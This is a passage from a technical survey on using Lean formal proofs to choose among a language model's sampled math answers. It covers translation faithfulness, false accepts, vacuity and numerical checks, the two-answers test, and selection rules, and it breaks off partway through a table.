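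SafeVerify combines several of these checks. *MAGENTA* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reject a proof if its theorem differs from the original statement, or if the file contains `sorry`, `admit`, a new axiom or `native_decide`. Because `native_decide` settles a claim by running compiled code, anyone relying on the proof has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel. Another tool, lean4checker, replays a finished file's contents, according to its entry in the references of *SorryDB* (2026).

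With these checks in place, an accepted proof establishes the statement that the translator wrote, whether or not it was the right one.

### What a failure can mean

A candidate can end up without a proof for several reasons.

- **The answer is wrong.** If the translation is faithful, the statement is false and has no proof.
- **The translation is bad.** Lean may reject the statement as ill-typed, or the translator may have turned a right answer into a false claim.
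- **Something is missing from the library.** The proof may need a theorem that Mathlib doesn't contain. Sometimes even a definition is missing, so that nobody can write the statement without building the theory first.
- **The search was too short.** A prover that succeeds on a statement in 20% of its attempts leaves it unproved 80% of the time after one attempt, and 17% of the time after eight.

In one of Bourigault and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find the product of the cosines of 2π/15, 4π/15, 8π/15 and 16π/15. The right answer, 1/16, appeared in 84% of the solver's samples, and the rest gave 1/32 or 1/8. None of the three answers had a statement that type-checked, so Lean provided no evidence for or against any of them. A system that treated a missing proof as a rejection would have thrown out all three, including the right one.

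A failed proof attempt counts against an answer, but only slightly if the prover is weak. Suppose a prover proves 30% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones. These rates are close to what Feng and Shi measured, the first on MATH-500 and the second on average across their tests. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, an accepted proof raises that chance to 81%, while a failed attempt lowers it only to 43%. If the prover could prove 95% of right answers and still proved 7% of wrong ones, a failed attempt would lower the chance to 5%.

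### What happened to 1,403 answer classes

In their main experiment, Bourigault and colleagues used a general coding model as the translator for 378 MATH-500 problems and recorded how far each answer class got.

| Furthest stage reached | Answer classes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 140 | 10% |
| Type-checked, but no proof found | 271 | 19% |
| Lean rejected the statement as ill-typed | 251 | 18% |
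| No usable Lean statement | 741 | 53% |

The largest group may include classes that the system never tried to translate, since it translates only the four most common answers to each problem.

The 10% is a better result than it looks, because each problem has only one right answer. At most 378 of the 1,403 classes can be right, so even a perfect system would leave at least 73% of them without a proof.

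No proof search ran out of time. Bourigault and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck comes before proving, and the table supports this, since 71% of the classes never had a well-formed statement. But the absence of timeouts doesn't show that the search was good enough, because a tactic such as `norm_num` usually stops quickly when it can't finish a proof. The fixed list of tactics proved only about a third of the statements that type-checked. Some of the rest were surely false, but a trained prover might have proved others.

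The wording of the statements also made a large difference. When Goedel-Prover-V2-8B replaced the coding model as the translator, the same tactics proved 493 of the 1,380 classes, and the share of problems with at least one proved answer rose from 28% to 79%. The 32-billion-parameter version wrote statements that type-checked about as often, but the tactics proved only 347 of them. Its statements were apparently harder for simple tactics to prove, but they were not necessarily worse translations.

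More proofs are not always better. The 493 proved classes belong to about 299 problems, and each problem has only one right class, so at least 194 of the proofs support wrong answers, unless the software sorted some equal answers into different classes. The same calculation gives at least 35 such proofs for the coding model.

### Proving the opposite

A system can learn more from a failure if it also tries to prove that the statement is false. For the hiker's wrong answer, 5/2, that is easy:

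```lean
theorem not_five_halves :
    ¬ ∀ d : ℝ, 0 < d → 2 * d / (d / 2 + d / 3) = 5 / 2 := by
  intro h
  have h₁ := h 1 (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h₁
```

The symbol ¬ means "not". The proof assumes that the claim holds for every path length d, substitutes a path of 1 km, and derives the contradiction 12/5 = 5/2. If Lean accepts the proof, the system can drop 5/2 even though five of the eight samples gave that answer, and even if the prover never proves 12/5.

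The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its hypotheses. In the CD problem, the claim that CD = 5 is false because the integers C = −1 and D = 5 satisfy the equation and have a different product. A full disproof has to produce those integers and check the equation for every allowed x. Keeping the hypothesis and trying to prove CD ≠ 5 would be simpler but risky. If the translator had forgotten to exclude x = 3 and x = −8, no integers would satisfy the hypothesis. Lean would then accept a proof of CD ≠ −5 too, and the system would reject the right answer. The full negation is safe in this case because proving it requires integers that satisfy the hypothesis.

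Even a full disproof refutes only the formal statement. In the previous section's cubic equation, the formal statement left out the type of x, so Lean treated x as a natural number, and the statement with the right solutions, {3, 5, 7}, became false. A prover could disprove that statement, and the system would count the disproof as evidence against a right answer.

Yu and colleagues used disproof to find false statements in their benchmark. They negated each formal statement and ran existing provers, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on the negation. A prover refuted one statement, that the numbers with a certain property were exactly 6, 9 and 15, by testing 7. This step removed 1.6% of all statements. Disproof would probably remove a larger share in answer selection, where most candidates' statements should be false, than in a benchmark, where statements are supposed to be true. CovCal can record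 disproofs as a separate outcome but doesn't require them, and its published counts contain none.

### How often right answers get proved

Feng and Shi ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B once on each type-checked statement, with eight candidates per problem. They allowed only one attempt per statement because each extra round could require as many as eight more attempts per problem. The table shows how often selecting by proof gave the right answer for each of three solvers.

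| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.4% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 11.9% | 11.2% | 11.8% |
| AMC 2022–2023 | 13.3% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 6.9% | 3.6% |

This is only partly because some problems had no correct candidate. Gemini's candidates included the right answer on 80.6% of the MATH-500 problems. When they did, selecting by proof picked it about 39% of the time.

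Replacing DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with the 7-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover didn't help. Kimina-Prover proved the right answer on 29.1% of MATH-500 problems, against 31.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, and on 8.4% of AMC problems, against 14.5%. Feng and Shi describe DeepSeek-Prover-V2 as about twice as strong on AMC, but the set has only 83 problems, and the difference is 12 proofs against 7.

Lin and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts per problem, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator. They tested two existing provers, which handle one candidate at a time, and their own two Gobble-Provers, which handle all the candidates in one proof attempt. These are the shares of problems whose right answer had an accepted proof, with the strongest of their four solvers, Qwen3.5-9B:

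| Prover | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-1.7B | 49.8% | 42.5% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Gobble-Prover-1.7B | 51.2% | 37.5% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| Pythagoras-Prover-4B | 52.6% | 40.0% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Gobble-Prover-4B | 54.6% | 42.5% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

These provers are smaller than Feng and Shi's, yet they did much better on MATH-500, probably because of the extra attempts and the stronger translator. But on AIME, no combination of prover and solver exceeded 10%, or three problems out of 30, in any year.

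The solver's errors don't explain why the provers proved so few AIME problems. A majority vote over Qwen3.5-9B's answers was right on 94.1% of all 630 problems, so it was wrong on about 37. Even if all of those were AIME problems, the solver's candidates included the right answer on at least 53 of the 90, while the most successful prover, Pythagoras-Prover-4B, proved six.

The table below breaks down CovCal's results by difficulty and subject, but these results measure something different. The table again weights each answer by its number of samples, and some of the proved answers are wrong. The last column divides the proved share by the type-checked share to separate the effect of the tactics from that of the translator.

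| MATH-500 group | Problems | Type-checked | Proved | Proved, out of type-checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 35 | 80% | 44% | 55% |
| Level 2 | 64 | 73% | 33% | 45% |
| Level 3 | 80 | 63% | 23% | 36% |
| Level 4 | 97 | 62% | 19% | 31% |
| Level 5 (hardest) | 102 | 52% | 16% | 31% |
| Algebra | 241 | 66% | 23% | 35% |
| Number theory | 60 | 68% | 31% | 46% |
| Combinatorics | 30 | 62% | 28% | 45% |
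| Geometry | 24 | 49% | 19% | 40% |
| Calculus and analysis | 23 | 28% | 5% | 19% |

Results are worse at both stages for harder problems. A proof is also less reliable evidence that an answer is right. When at least one answer had a proof, the most common proved answer was right every time at level 1 but only 74% of the time at level 5.

Yao and colleagues say that Lean's libraries favour algebra and number theory over geometry and combinatorics. CovCal's figures only partly fit this. Geometry has a lower proved share than algebra, but the difference arises in translation. The tactics proved type-checked geometry statements slightly more often than type-checked algebra statements. Combinatorics did better than algebra, although its most common proved answer was wrong on 30% of the problems that had a proof. Calculus was weak at both stages, and only two of its problems had any proof. Yu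 and colleagues also found that trained provers did well in algebra and poorly in calculus. The subject groups other than algebra are small, so only the calculus gap is large enough to take seriously.

### Stronger provers

The provers in these tests had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and made few attempts. By late 2026, much stronger systems were proving research results in Lean. Leang and colleagues cite success rates of 99.2% on miniF2F, a set of formal contest problems, and 70.0% on PutnamBench, which draws on a hard undergraduate competition.

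For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), the system AxiomProver received a single file with the paper's three main theorems and no proofs. It wrote the Lean statements and complete proofs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a frontier model settled nine of a hundred open conjectures, with Lean proofs that depend only on the three standard axioms. Gaps in Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, can still limit work at this level. The paper notes that a Lean file couldn't state in general terms that an object is a "stationary integral varifold", a kind of generalised surface, presumably because Mathlib doesn't define one.

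No published study seems to have used a prover of this strength to choose among sampled answers. MAGENTA, the system from Leang and colleagues, comes closest, but it works on one answer at a time. A solver proposes an answer, a translator writes the Lean statement, and a judge model checks that the statement matches the problem. The prover then tries to prove the statement, using the solver's reasoning as a plan. If it fails, the judge model reads the attempt and decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault. The system repairs the proof if only the code is at fault, and otherwise has the solver find a new answer. A failed proof can therefore overturn an answer, but this depends on a language model's judgement of why the proof failed.

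MAGENTA ended with a verified correct answer to all 30 AIME 2026 problems, both with Leanstral 1.5, an open 119-billion-parameter prover from Mistral, and with GPT-5.6 Sol as the prover. On the same benchmark, none of Lin and colleagues' small provers managed more than two problems.

Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Lin and colleagues also tried Leanstral 1.5 in their own system, where it made five separate attempts per statement and could not revise them in response to Lean's errors. It proved 34.0% of the statements across their five datasets, slightly below Gobble-Prover-1.7B's 35.7%, although some of its proofs failed only because it had altered the statement. In MAGENTA, Leanstral works as an agent that can test and revise its code, and its successful runs took about 300 internal steps on a typical problem and up to 3,000 on the hardest.

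Leang and colleagues tested this feedback on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. With 8 to 16 independent attempts per problem, their system verified one solution. When it could learn from the errors Lean reported, it verified all six.

MAGENTA's perfect AIME score also depended on allowing many attempts at translation. The open translator, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, needed about 120 tries to produce an acceptable statement for every AIME 2026 problem. Within six tries, it had done so for only about 68% of them. This may be why another experiment by Leang and colleagues, using the same translator and judge, produced verified proofs for only 63.3% of the problems.

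MAGENTA was compared with models that give a single answer, not with voting or a reward model, so the results don't show how much a strong prover would add to answer selection. AIME 2026 would be a poor test of this anyway, because Claude Opus 5 also got all 30 problems right, answering each one once without Lean.

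## Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A false accept is a wrong answer whose Lean statement has an accepted proof. A faithful statement of a wrong answer would be false and have no proof, so every false accept requires an unfaithful translation.

*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translators, classifies translation errors by their effect on truth. In "error induction", the translator turns a true claim into a false statement, so a right answer can't get a proof. In "silent correction", the translator turns a false claim into a true statement, so a wrong answer can get a proof. "Semantic drift" covers other changes in meaning.

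*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example of drift. A continuous function on a non-empty compact set, such as a closed interval, attains its maximum, so there is a single point x where its value is at least as large as at every point y. Swapping the quantifiers gives "for every y there is an x where the value is at least as large", which is trivially true because x can be y. Both versions have proofs, so an accepted proof doesn't show which one the translator wrote. Similarly, the proof accepted for a right answer may be of a statement that has little to do with the problem.

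### How a wrong answer gets a proof

The simplest case is a trivial identity. One of the MATH-500 problems that Bourigault and colleagues used is about an equilateral triangle inscribed in the parabola x² = 8y, with one corner at the parabola's vertex. The question is how long its sides are. The answer is 16√3, which 28 of the 32 samples gave, but Lean rejected its statement as ill-typed. One sample gave 16, and the translator wrote this:

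```lean
theorem side_length : (16 : ℚ) = 16 := by norm_num
```

The statement leaves out the triangle and the parabola, and the same line would work for any other number. Since 16 was the only answer with a proof, Lean-first selection would return it, even though the vote was 28 to 1 for the right answer.

The translator can also drop a condition. Lin and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks how many children share 12 candies if each child gets 4. A faithful statement for the candidate 3 would be `3 * 4 = 12`. The translation leaves out the 4 and requires only that the answer divide 12, which amounts to `3 ∣ 12`. A prover could also prove the corresponding statements for the wrong answers 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12, so only candidates that don't divide 12, such as 5, still fail.

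Bare existence claims are similar. For a problem whose answer is 129, CovCal's translator wrote:

```lean
∃ n, n > 125 ∧ n = 129
```

The statement is that some number is greater than 125 and equal to 129. It omits the condition that makes 129 the answer, so it would be just as true with 130. In a less obvious case from Lin and colleagues, the problem is to find the quotient when x⁶ − 3 is divided by x + 1. The Lean version is that some polynomial r satisfies x⁶ − 3 = (x + 1)q + r, where q is the candidate answer. The remainder on division by x + 1 must be a constant, but the translator left that out. Any q then works, because r can make up the difference, and Lean accepted both 1 and 2 as the quotient.

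Contradictory hypotheses are harder to spot because the statement may look like the problem. In another of Lin and colleagues' cases, the problem defines its own operation on complex numbers, (a + bi) ⊗ (c + di) = ac + bdi, and says that z ⊗ z = z² + 40. The question is what |z|² equals, and the answer is 50. The translator replaced ⊗ with ordinary multiplication:

```lean
theorem norm_sq (z : ℂ) (hz : z * z = z ^ 2 + 40) :
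    z.re ^ 2 + z.im ^ 2 = 25
```

No complex number satisfies `hz`, since z · z is z². The theorem is therefore true whatever number follows the last equals sign, and Lean accepted proofs for 0 and 25.

Provers do find contradictions in a statement's hypotheses. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a statement in an early version of CombiBench, a set of formal combinatorics problems, about an infinite word that repeats with a certain minimal period. The hypotheses implied that 0 was not a period, but 0 is always a period, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. A model used this contradiction to prove the goal without doing any combinatorics. The benchmark's creators have since corrected the statement.

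In all four cases, the bad statement could be proved for several answers. A misreading can also produce a sensible statement that can be proved for only one answer, which is wrong. If the translator reads the leaking bucket from earlier as losing two thirds of a gallon per mile, only 0 can be proved. This kind of error is the hardest to detect, because the statement looks normal until someone compares it with the problem.

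### How often it happens

Bourigault and colleagues audited the proofs from CovCal's main run on MATH-500, in which the translator was the general coding model. An automated check first sorted all 314 proved statements:

| Type of statement | Share |
|---|---|
| True arithmetic, such as 2 · 2003 − 1 = 4005 | 40.1% |
| True "structural" claims, about divisors or with quantifiers | 33.4% |
| Trivial identities | 22.9% |
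| Apparently false arithmetic | 2.5% |

The first two groups make up the 74% that the check classified as non-trivial and correct. The last group contains errors by the check itself, which had marked 3/20 = 0.15 as false. Almost a quarter of the proofs were trivial identities, although the translation prompt forbids them.

One annotator then read 45 examples drawn from different groups. All six arithmetic statements were faithful, but none of the six structural ones were, because they stated a true side fact or a bare existence claim and left out the problem's condition. Weighted by group size, the results suggest that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful.

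That figure is rough. The usual 95% interval for six out of six extends down to 54%, and the interval for none out of six extends up to 46%. Still, the audit is good evidence that a statement can easily be wrong for the problem even when it is true and non-trivial.

The most common proved answer was right on 86% of the problems that had a proof. This is probably because most of the solver's samples were right to begin with, and the translator can write an irrelevant true statement for a right answer as easily as for a wrong one. Majority voting alone was 91% accurate in this experiment. High accuracy among accepted answers is therefore weak evidence that the proofs are about the problem.

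Feng and Shi instead counted how many wrong candidates received a complete proof. With one proof attempt per statement, the average was about 7%, ranging from 1% to 14% across combinations of benchmark and solver. They excluded proofs that compiled but still contained `sorry`, which made up more than half of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's apparent successes on MATH-500.

In Lin and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator, only 0.7–1.2% of the values Lean accepted were wrong, depending on the prover.

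These figures look like three estimates of one error rate, but they have different denominators:

| Study | Figure | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bourigault and colleagues | about 57% unfaithful | proved statements, for right and wrong answers |
| Feng and Shi | about 7% proved | wrong candidates |
| Lin and colleagues | 0.7–1.2% wrong | accepted values |

The first figure includes right answers with irrelevant proofs, but the other two do not. The second depends on how often the prover succeeds, since a prover that proves nothing has no false accepts. The third depends on this too, and on how many wrong candidates there are to prove.

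In the earlier example, a prover proved 30% of right answers and 7% of wrong ones. With one wrong candidate for each right one, 19% of the accepted answers would be wrong. With seven wrong candidates for each right one, Lean would accept 49 wrong answers for every 30 right ones, so 62% of the accepted answers would be wrong. Feng and Shi's solvers had to list eight different answers to each problem, so at least seven were usually wrong. Lin and colleagues sampled eight separate solutions, which often agree, and stopped at the first accepted proof. Their lower figure is therefore partly due to fewer chances to accept a wrong answer.

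False accepts also cluster, because a statement that lets one wrong answer through will often let others through. The 7% of wrong candidates that were accepted may therefore come from a small share of the problems.

In CovCal, at least 35 of the 140 proved answer classes were wrong, so at least 25% of accepted answers were wrong, compared with about 1% for Lin and colleagues. The translator is probably the main reason for the difference, but the solvers, problems and provers differ too.

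Another likely reason is that CovCal tries several translations of each answer, some repaired using Lean's error messages, and counts the answer as proved if any translation is proved. Each extra translation is another chance to produce a statement that is irrelevant but easy to prove.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-5.2 agent translate 227 university-level statements into Lean with different sets of tools. Letting the agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that type-checked by 49 percentage points on average, but the share that also passed a test of faithfulness rose by only 27 points. With this feedback, runs of one or two steps gave a faithful statement 83% of the time, and runs of 19 to 24 steps only 12%. Hard problems presumably take more steps, so the length of a run isn't necessarily the cause.

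### Asking a language model

The obvious remedy is to ask a language model whether the Lean statement matches the problem. Yao and colleagues' selection system includes a judge of this kind. Zhang and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which graded each statement from 0 to 10. A statement passed if it type-checked and both grades were at least 9.

To test this rule, three people reviewed 59 translations by another system, Aristotle. The majority of reviewers agreed with the rule's result on 54 of them (91.5%). They agreed on 44 of the 46 translations that passed (95.7%), but on only 10 of the 13 that failed.

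The 95.7% is weak evidence that the judges are reliable enough for answer selection, because most of Aristotle's translations were faithful and even a careless judge would have had a good record. According to the reviewers, only six of the statements that type-checked were unfaithful. The judges passed two of them, though the reviewers disagreed among themselves about one of the two. When a wrong answer has a proof, its statement is always unfaithful, so answer selection depends on how often the judges pass unfaithful statements, and six cases are too few to estimate that rate.

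Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, used larger samples to compare a single GPT-5.5 judge with a stack of checks on three sets of labelled statements. The stack includes a second way of using language models, called back-translation, in which one model turns the Lean code into plain English without seeing the original and another compares that English with the original. It also includes the vacuity and numerical checks described below, and it flags a statement that fails any check. The first two columns of figures are calculated from the paper's counts.

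| Statements | Bad ones passed by GPT-5.5 | Bad ones passed by the stack | Good ones flagged by GPT-5.5 | Good ones flagged by the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 9.7% | 1.7% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate-level problems | 9.4% | 2.8% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 12.7% | 6.9% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

The single judge passed about one bad statement in ten. The stack passed fewer, but it also flagged far more good statements. Back-translation seems to account for much of the gain. On the graduate-level problems, GPT-5.5 alone caught 96 of the 106 bad statements, and the two language-model checks together caught 101. The mechanical checks caught one or two more. The statements tested are library theorems and textbook exercises, so the rates may differ for candidate answers.

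Judges tend to miss errors that depend on Lean's conventions. One statement in Zhang and colleagues' review is that a non-empty set of square matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity, and the statement is false. Gemini graded it 10 and GPT-5.2 graded it 6. The three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

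As translators improve, a judge's objections become less informative. Let e be the share of a translator's type-checked statements that are unfaithful, m the chance that the judge passes an unfaithful one, and f the chance that it rejects a faithful one. Zhang and colleagues write the share of rejections that are real errors as

$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m) + (1-e)f}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 10% of wrong statements and rejects 10% of correct ones. If the translator gets 30% of its statements wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors, but if it gets 1% wrong, only 8% are. Something similar happened when GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 statements, and language models with access to Lean reviewed them and found real errors in only four. Opus 5.5 was one of the reviewers, so it was partly reviewing its own work. But Lean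 also proved that nine pairs of statements GPT-5.2 had graded differently were equivalent, and that result doesn't depend on any reviewer.

Wrongly rejecting a proof usually does limited harm in answer selection, because the right answer is left unresolved and the system can fall back on the majority vote. Wrongly accepting one is worse, since Lean-first selection may then overrule a correct majority. It is therefore reasonable to prefer a strict judge, as long as it doesn't reject most of the good proofs.

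### Vacuity checks

A vacuity check looks for statements that are true for an empty reason. To find contradictory hypotheses, one can keep them and replace the conclusion with `False`. If Lean accepts a proof, nothing satisfies the hypotheses. For the ⊗ problem:

```lean
theorem no_such_z (z : ℂ) (hz : z * z = z ^ 2 + 40) : False := by
  have h : (40 : ℂ) = 0 := by linear_combination (-1 : ℂ) * hz
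  norm_num at h
```

The second line subtracts z² from both sides to get 40 = 0, and the third notes that this is absurd.

Mei and Douglas use a variant that needs no new proof. They replace the goal of the finished proof with a meaningless placeholder and run the proof again. If the proof still works, it never depended on the goal. This suits answer selection well because every accepted candidate already has a proof to rerun.

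The variant caught an error that all the language-model judges had missed. The source lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of increasing distance from the origin, but the Lean version ordered them by real part. No such ordering exists, because some zeros have real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. The hypotheses therefore contradicted each other, and the statement could be proved without establishing anything about the zeros.

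Whether a check finds a contradiction can depend on where a condition appears in the statement. In another of Lin and colleagues' cases, y varies inversely with √x, y is 15 when x is 24, and the question is what x is when y is 3. The answer is 600, but Lean accepted 576 and 1200. The Lean version made y = 15 and x = 24 hypotheses about the same x and y that appear in the conclusion, "if y = 3, then x is the candidate". The hypotheses are consistent until y = 3 is added, so a check that replaces the whole conclusion, including "if y = 3", would miss the contradiction.

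Other checks look for statements that are too easy. Mei and Douglas test whether a basic tactic such as `rfl` or `simp` proves the goal immediately, which would catch 16 = 16. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a set of graduate algebra problems in Lean, comes with a list of suspicious patterns, such as "there is an x such that True" and conclusions of the form "P or not P". Checking for listed patterns takes little compute, but it misses trivial statements that don't match any of them.

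In answer selection, an easy proof is weak evidence that a problem was mistranslated, because basic tactics also prove good translations, such as the one for the 2003rd odd number. False alarms were common even on library theorems. Mei and Douglas's vacuity check flagged 12 statements from research-level projects, and experts found that 8 of them were fine.

In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested checks of this sort on 1,527 statements with human or built-in labels. Their tool, also called ProofPatch, is for people who review Lean statements. It tries to prove `False` from the hypotheses, searches for counterexamples, and drops each hypothesis in turn to see whether the statement still holds. It flagged 47 statements for counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses, and 45 of those flags were correct. With unnecessary hypotheses included, it flagged 85 statements, 75 of them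 correctly.

But these flags covered only 5–8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent but didn't match the original problem, which nobody can detect without reading that problem. A language-model judge found 87% of the unfaithful statements in the same data, though only 40 of its 78 flags on graduate-level statements were right.

### Numerical checks

Mei and Douglas's program checks a Lean statement numerically. It translates the statement into ordinary numerical code, picks points from the stated domain, and compares the two sides of the equation at those points. It can't handle some statements, such as those involving limits or infinite sums, and it can miss a domain that is slightly wrong because it tests only some of the points.

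Its flags were reliable. On the graduate-level problems it flagged 76 statements. The dataset had labelled 41 of these correct, but expert review found real defects in all 41. Most of the defects were errors in the textbook, which the translator had copied faithfully. One defective statement gave a bound on a power series that fails for e^z, and every language-model judge had passed it.

This check finds false statements, but in a false accept the statement is true, because Lean has accepted a proof of it. Testing 16 = 16 or 6 ∣ 12 numerically will only confirm it. CovCal's automated check has the same limitation, which is why it passed 74% of the statements when only about 43% were faithful. At most, numerical testing can hint that the hypotheses may be contradictory, if the program finds no numbers that satisfy them.

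Numerical checks would be more useful for unresolved answers. If a check shows that the statement for a popular candidate is false, either the answer or the translation is wrong, and a second translation might show which.

### The two-answers test

Lin and colleagues' test relies on the problem having only one answer, which the other checks ignore. They try different values in place of the answer in the Lean statement. Only the right value makes a faithful statement true, so if Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the statement can't be faithful.

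In the candies problem, Lean accepts proofs of both 3 and 6, so the formal statement is faulty. The proofs therefore give no reason to prefer one answer over the other. The faulty statement doesn't rule out either answer, and the correct answer is in fact 3.

To see how often this happens, Lin and colleagues had each of the three open translators mentioned earlier translate every problem twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. They kept the problems for which both versions type-checked, then gave every statement the same eight values, the right answer and seven wrong ones made by altering it at random. Their two provers, which they had trained to look for proofs that work for more than one value, made ten attempts each.

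| Benchmark | Some value accepted | Two values accepted (flagged) | Flagged, out of those with an accepted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.8% | 4.7% | 9% |
| AMC 2023 | 38.4% | 4.7% | 12% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 11.7% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.3% | 12.2% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.3% | 5.2% | 36% |
| All | 45.8% | 5.4% | 12% |

The overall 5.4% understates the problem, because the test can only flag a statement that a prover can prove, and more than half had no accepted value. Among the rest, about one in eight was demonstrably unfaithful. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the share was about half or more. Few AIME statements had any proof, and the faithful ones are hard to prove, so unfaithful ones make up much of those that were proved. A proof is therefore more suspect on a hard problem than on an easy one. It made no clear difference whether the translator had started from a right or wrong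 answer.

Lin and colleagues then asked two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, to judge whether 225 flagged statements, including some from other experiments, were faithful. Both models called 187 (83.1%) unfaithful and 17 (7.6%) faithful, and they didn't agree on the other 21.

For the 17, Lin and colleagues told the models that the problem had a unique answer and that Lean had accepted two values, then asked why they considered the statement faithful. Both models changed all 17 verdicts. This is weak evidence, because the question practically gave the expected answer. Language models often back down when a user challenges them, and nobody similarly challenged these models on statements known to be faithful. A manual review of cases that the models had considered faithful is better evidence, since it found specific errors. In one of these cases, a school has 360 pupils, 15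 of whom take none of three subjects. The Lean version gave the three subjects 360 pupils in total and also required 360 minus that total to be 15.

The test doesn't really need the judges' approval, because the conclusion follows logically if the problem has one answer and the two values differ. The experiment is more informative about the judges, since Gemini called 16% of these bad statements faithful and GPT-6 Astra called 8% faithful.

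False alarms can occur when those conditions fail. The problem may have several right answers, or the software may treat two forms of one value as different. The slot can also cause a false alarm. If a faithful statement ends in `n = 2` and n is a natural number, then `n = 5 / 2` is also true, because Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers.

The misses are more serious. The test can't detect a misreading that has a single wrong answer, like the bucket that loses two thirds of a gallon per mile. It also misses a bad statement if a second value that works is never tried, or if the prover can't prove that value. A system that stops at the first accepted proof will rarely find a second one, so using the test properly requires extra attempts. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the translator and fewer attempts per statement, the test flagged 11 of 626 problems, or 1.8%.

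## Combining Lean's verdicts with votes and scores

Lean can accept a wrong answer, and most of the samples can give the same wrong answer. A selection system therefore needs a rule for choosing an answer when the one Lean accepts isn't the most common.

### Four selection rules

*Lean-first selection* gives a proof complete priority over the vote:

1. If Lean accepts an answer, return it.
2. Otherwise, return the largest class.

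This leaves open what to do when Lean accepts several answers. Lin and colleagues mostly avoid the question by stopping at the first accepted proof. Bourigault and colleagues try all the translated answers and return the accepted one with the most votes, but by default they ignore the proofs for a problem if Lean has accepted two different answers.

Yao and colleagues add a minimum number of votes, to limit the damage from mistranslated problems:

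1. Hold a vote among the accepted answers only.
2. If the winner has at least m votes, return it. (The user sets m in advance.)
3. Otherwise, return the winner of the ordinary vote.

Lean can also act as a filter on a reward model's ranking:

1. Score every solution with the reward model.
2. Set aside the solutions whose answers Lean hasn't accepted.
3. Return the highest-scoring solution that remains, or the highest-scoring one overall if none remains.

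Yao and colleagues also suggest using the reward model's scores to find hard problems, where the model is more likely to be wrong, and relying on proofs for those problems. But proofs are rarer and less reliable on hard problems.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use a rule that they summarise as "votes propose, proofs dispose":

1. Take the most common answer.
2. Try to prove that answer and no other.
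3. Mark it as verified if Lean accepts it, and as unverified otherwise.

This rule can't change which answer the selector picks, so it can't make the selector more accurate. Chen and colleagues instead use Lean's verdict to train the solver.

In the hiker problem, five samples gave 2.5, two gave 2.4 (the right answer), and one gave 2. The table shows which answer each rule returns if Lean accepts only 2.4, and which it returns if a bad translation leads Lean to accept only 2.

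| Rule | Lean accepts only 2.4 | Lean accepts only 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lean-first | 2.4 | 2 |
| Vote among accepted answers, minimum two votes | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Filter on reward model B | 2.4 | 2 |
| Vote proposes, proof decides | 2.5, unverified | 2.5, unverified |

In the last column, the filter returns a solution that the reward model scored at 0.10, because the filter ignores how low a score is once Lean has accepted the answer. Lean-first selection ignores the vote count in the same way.

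### When a proof should overturn the vote

Suppose only two answers remain, A and B, and exactly one is right. Lean has accepted A, while B is unresolved. Let t be the chance that Lean accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Both account for failures in translation as well as in the proof.

If A is right, its proof succeeded, which has chance t, and the wrong answer B didn't get a proof, which has chance 1 − f. If B is right, A got a proof it shouldn't have, with chance f, and the attempt on B failed, with chance 1 − t. If these events are independent, we can multiply the chances within each case. Bayes' rule then says to multiply the odds we had before by the ratio of the two results. Using the votes as the prior odds gives

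$$\text{odds that A is right} = \frac{\text{votes for A}}{\text{votes for B}} \times \frac{t(1-f)}{f(1-t)}$$

Feng and Shi measured t at about 0.31 on MATH-500 and an average f of about 0.07, with one proof attempt per statement. The factor is (0.31 × 0.93) / (0.07 × 0.69), or about 6. If B leads the vote 5 to 3, the odds for A rise from 3/5 to about 3.6, a 78% chance that A is right, so the proof should overturn the vote. If B leads 7 to 1, the odds for A rise to about 6/7, a 46% chance, so the vote should stand.

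The table repeats this for two other pairs of rates. The first has far fewer false accepts. The second uses Feng and Shi's result on AMC, a harder benchmark, where their prover proved 14.5% of right answers. All the percentages are illustrative, since they depend on the assumptions above.

| t | f | Factor | Chance A is right, B leads 5 to 3 | Chance A is right, B leads 7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
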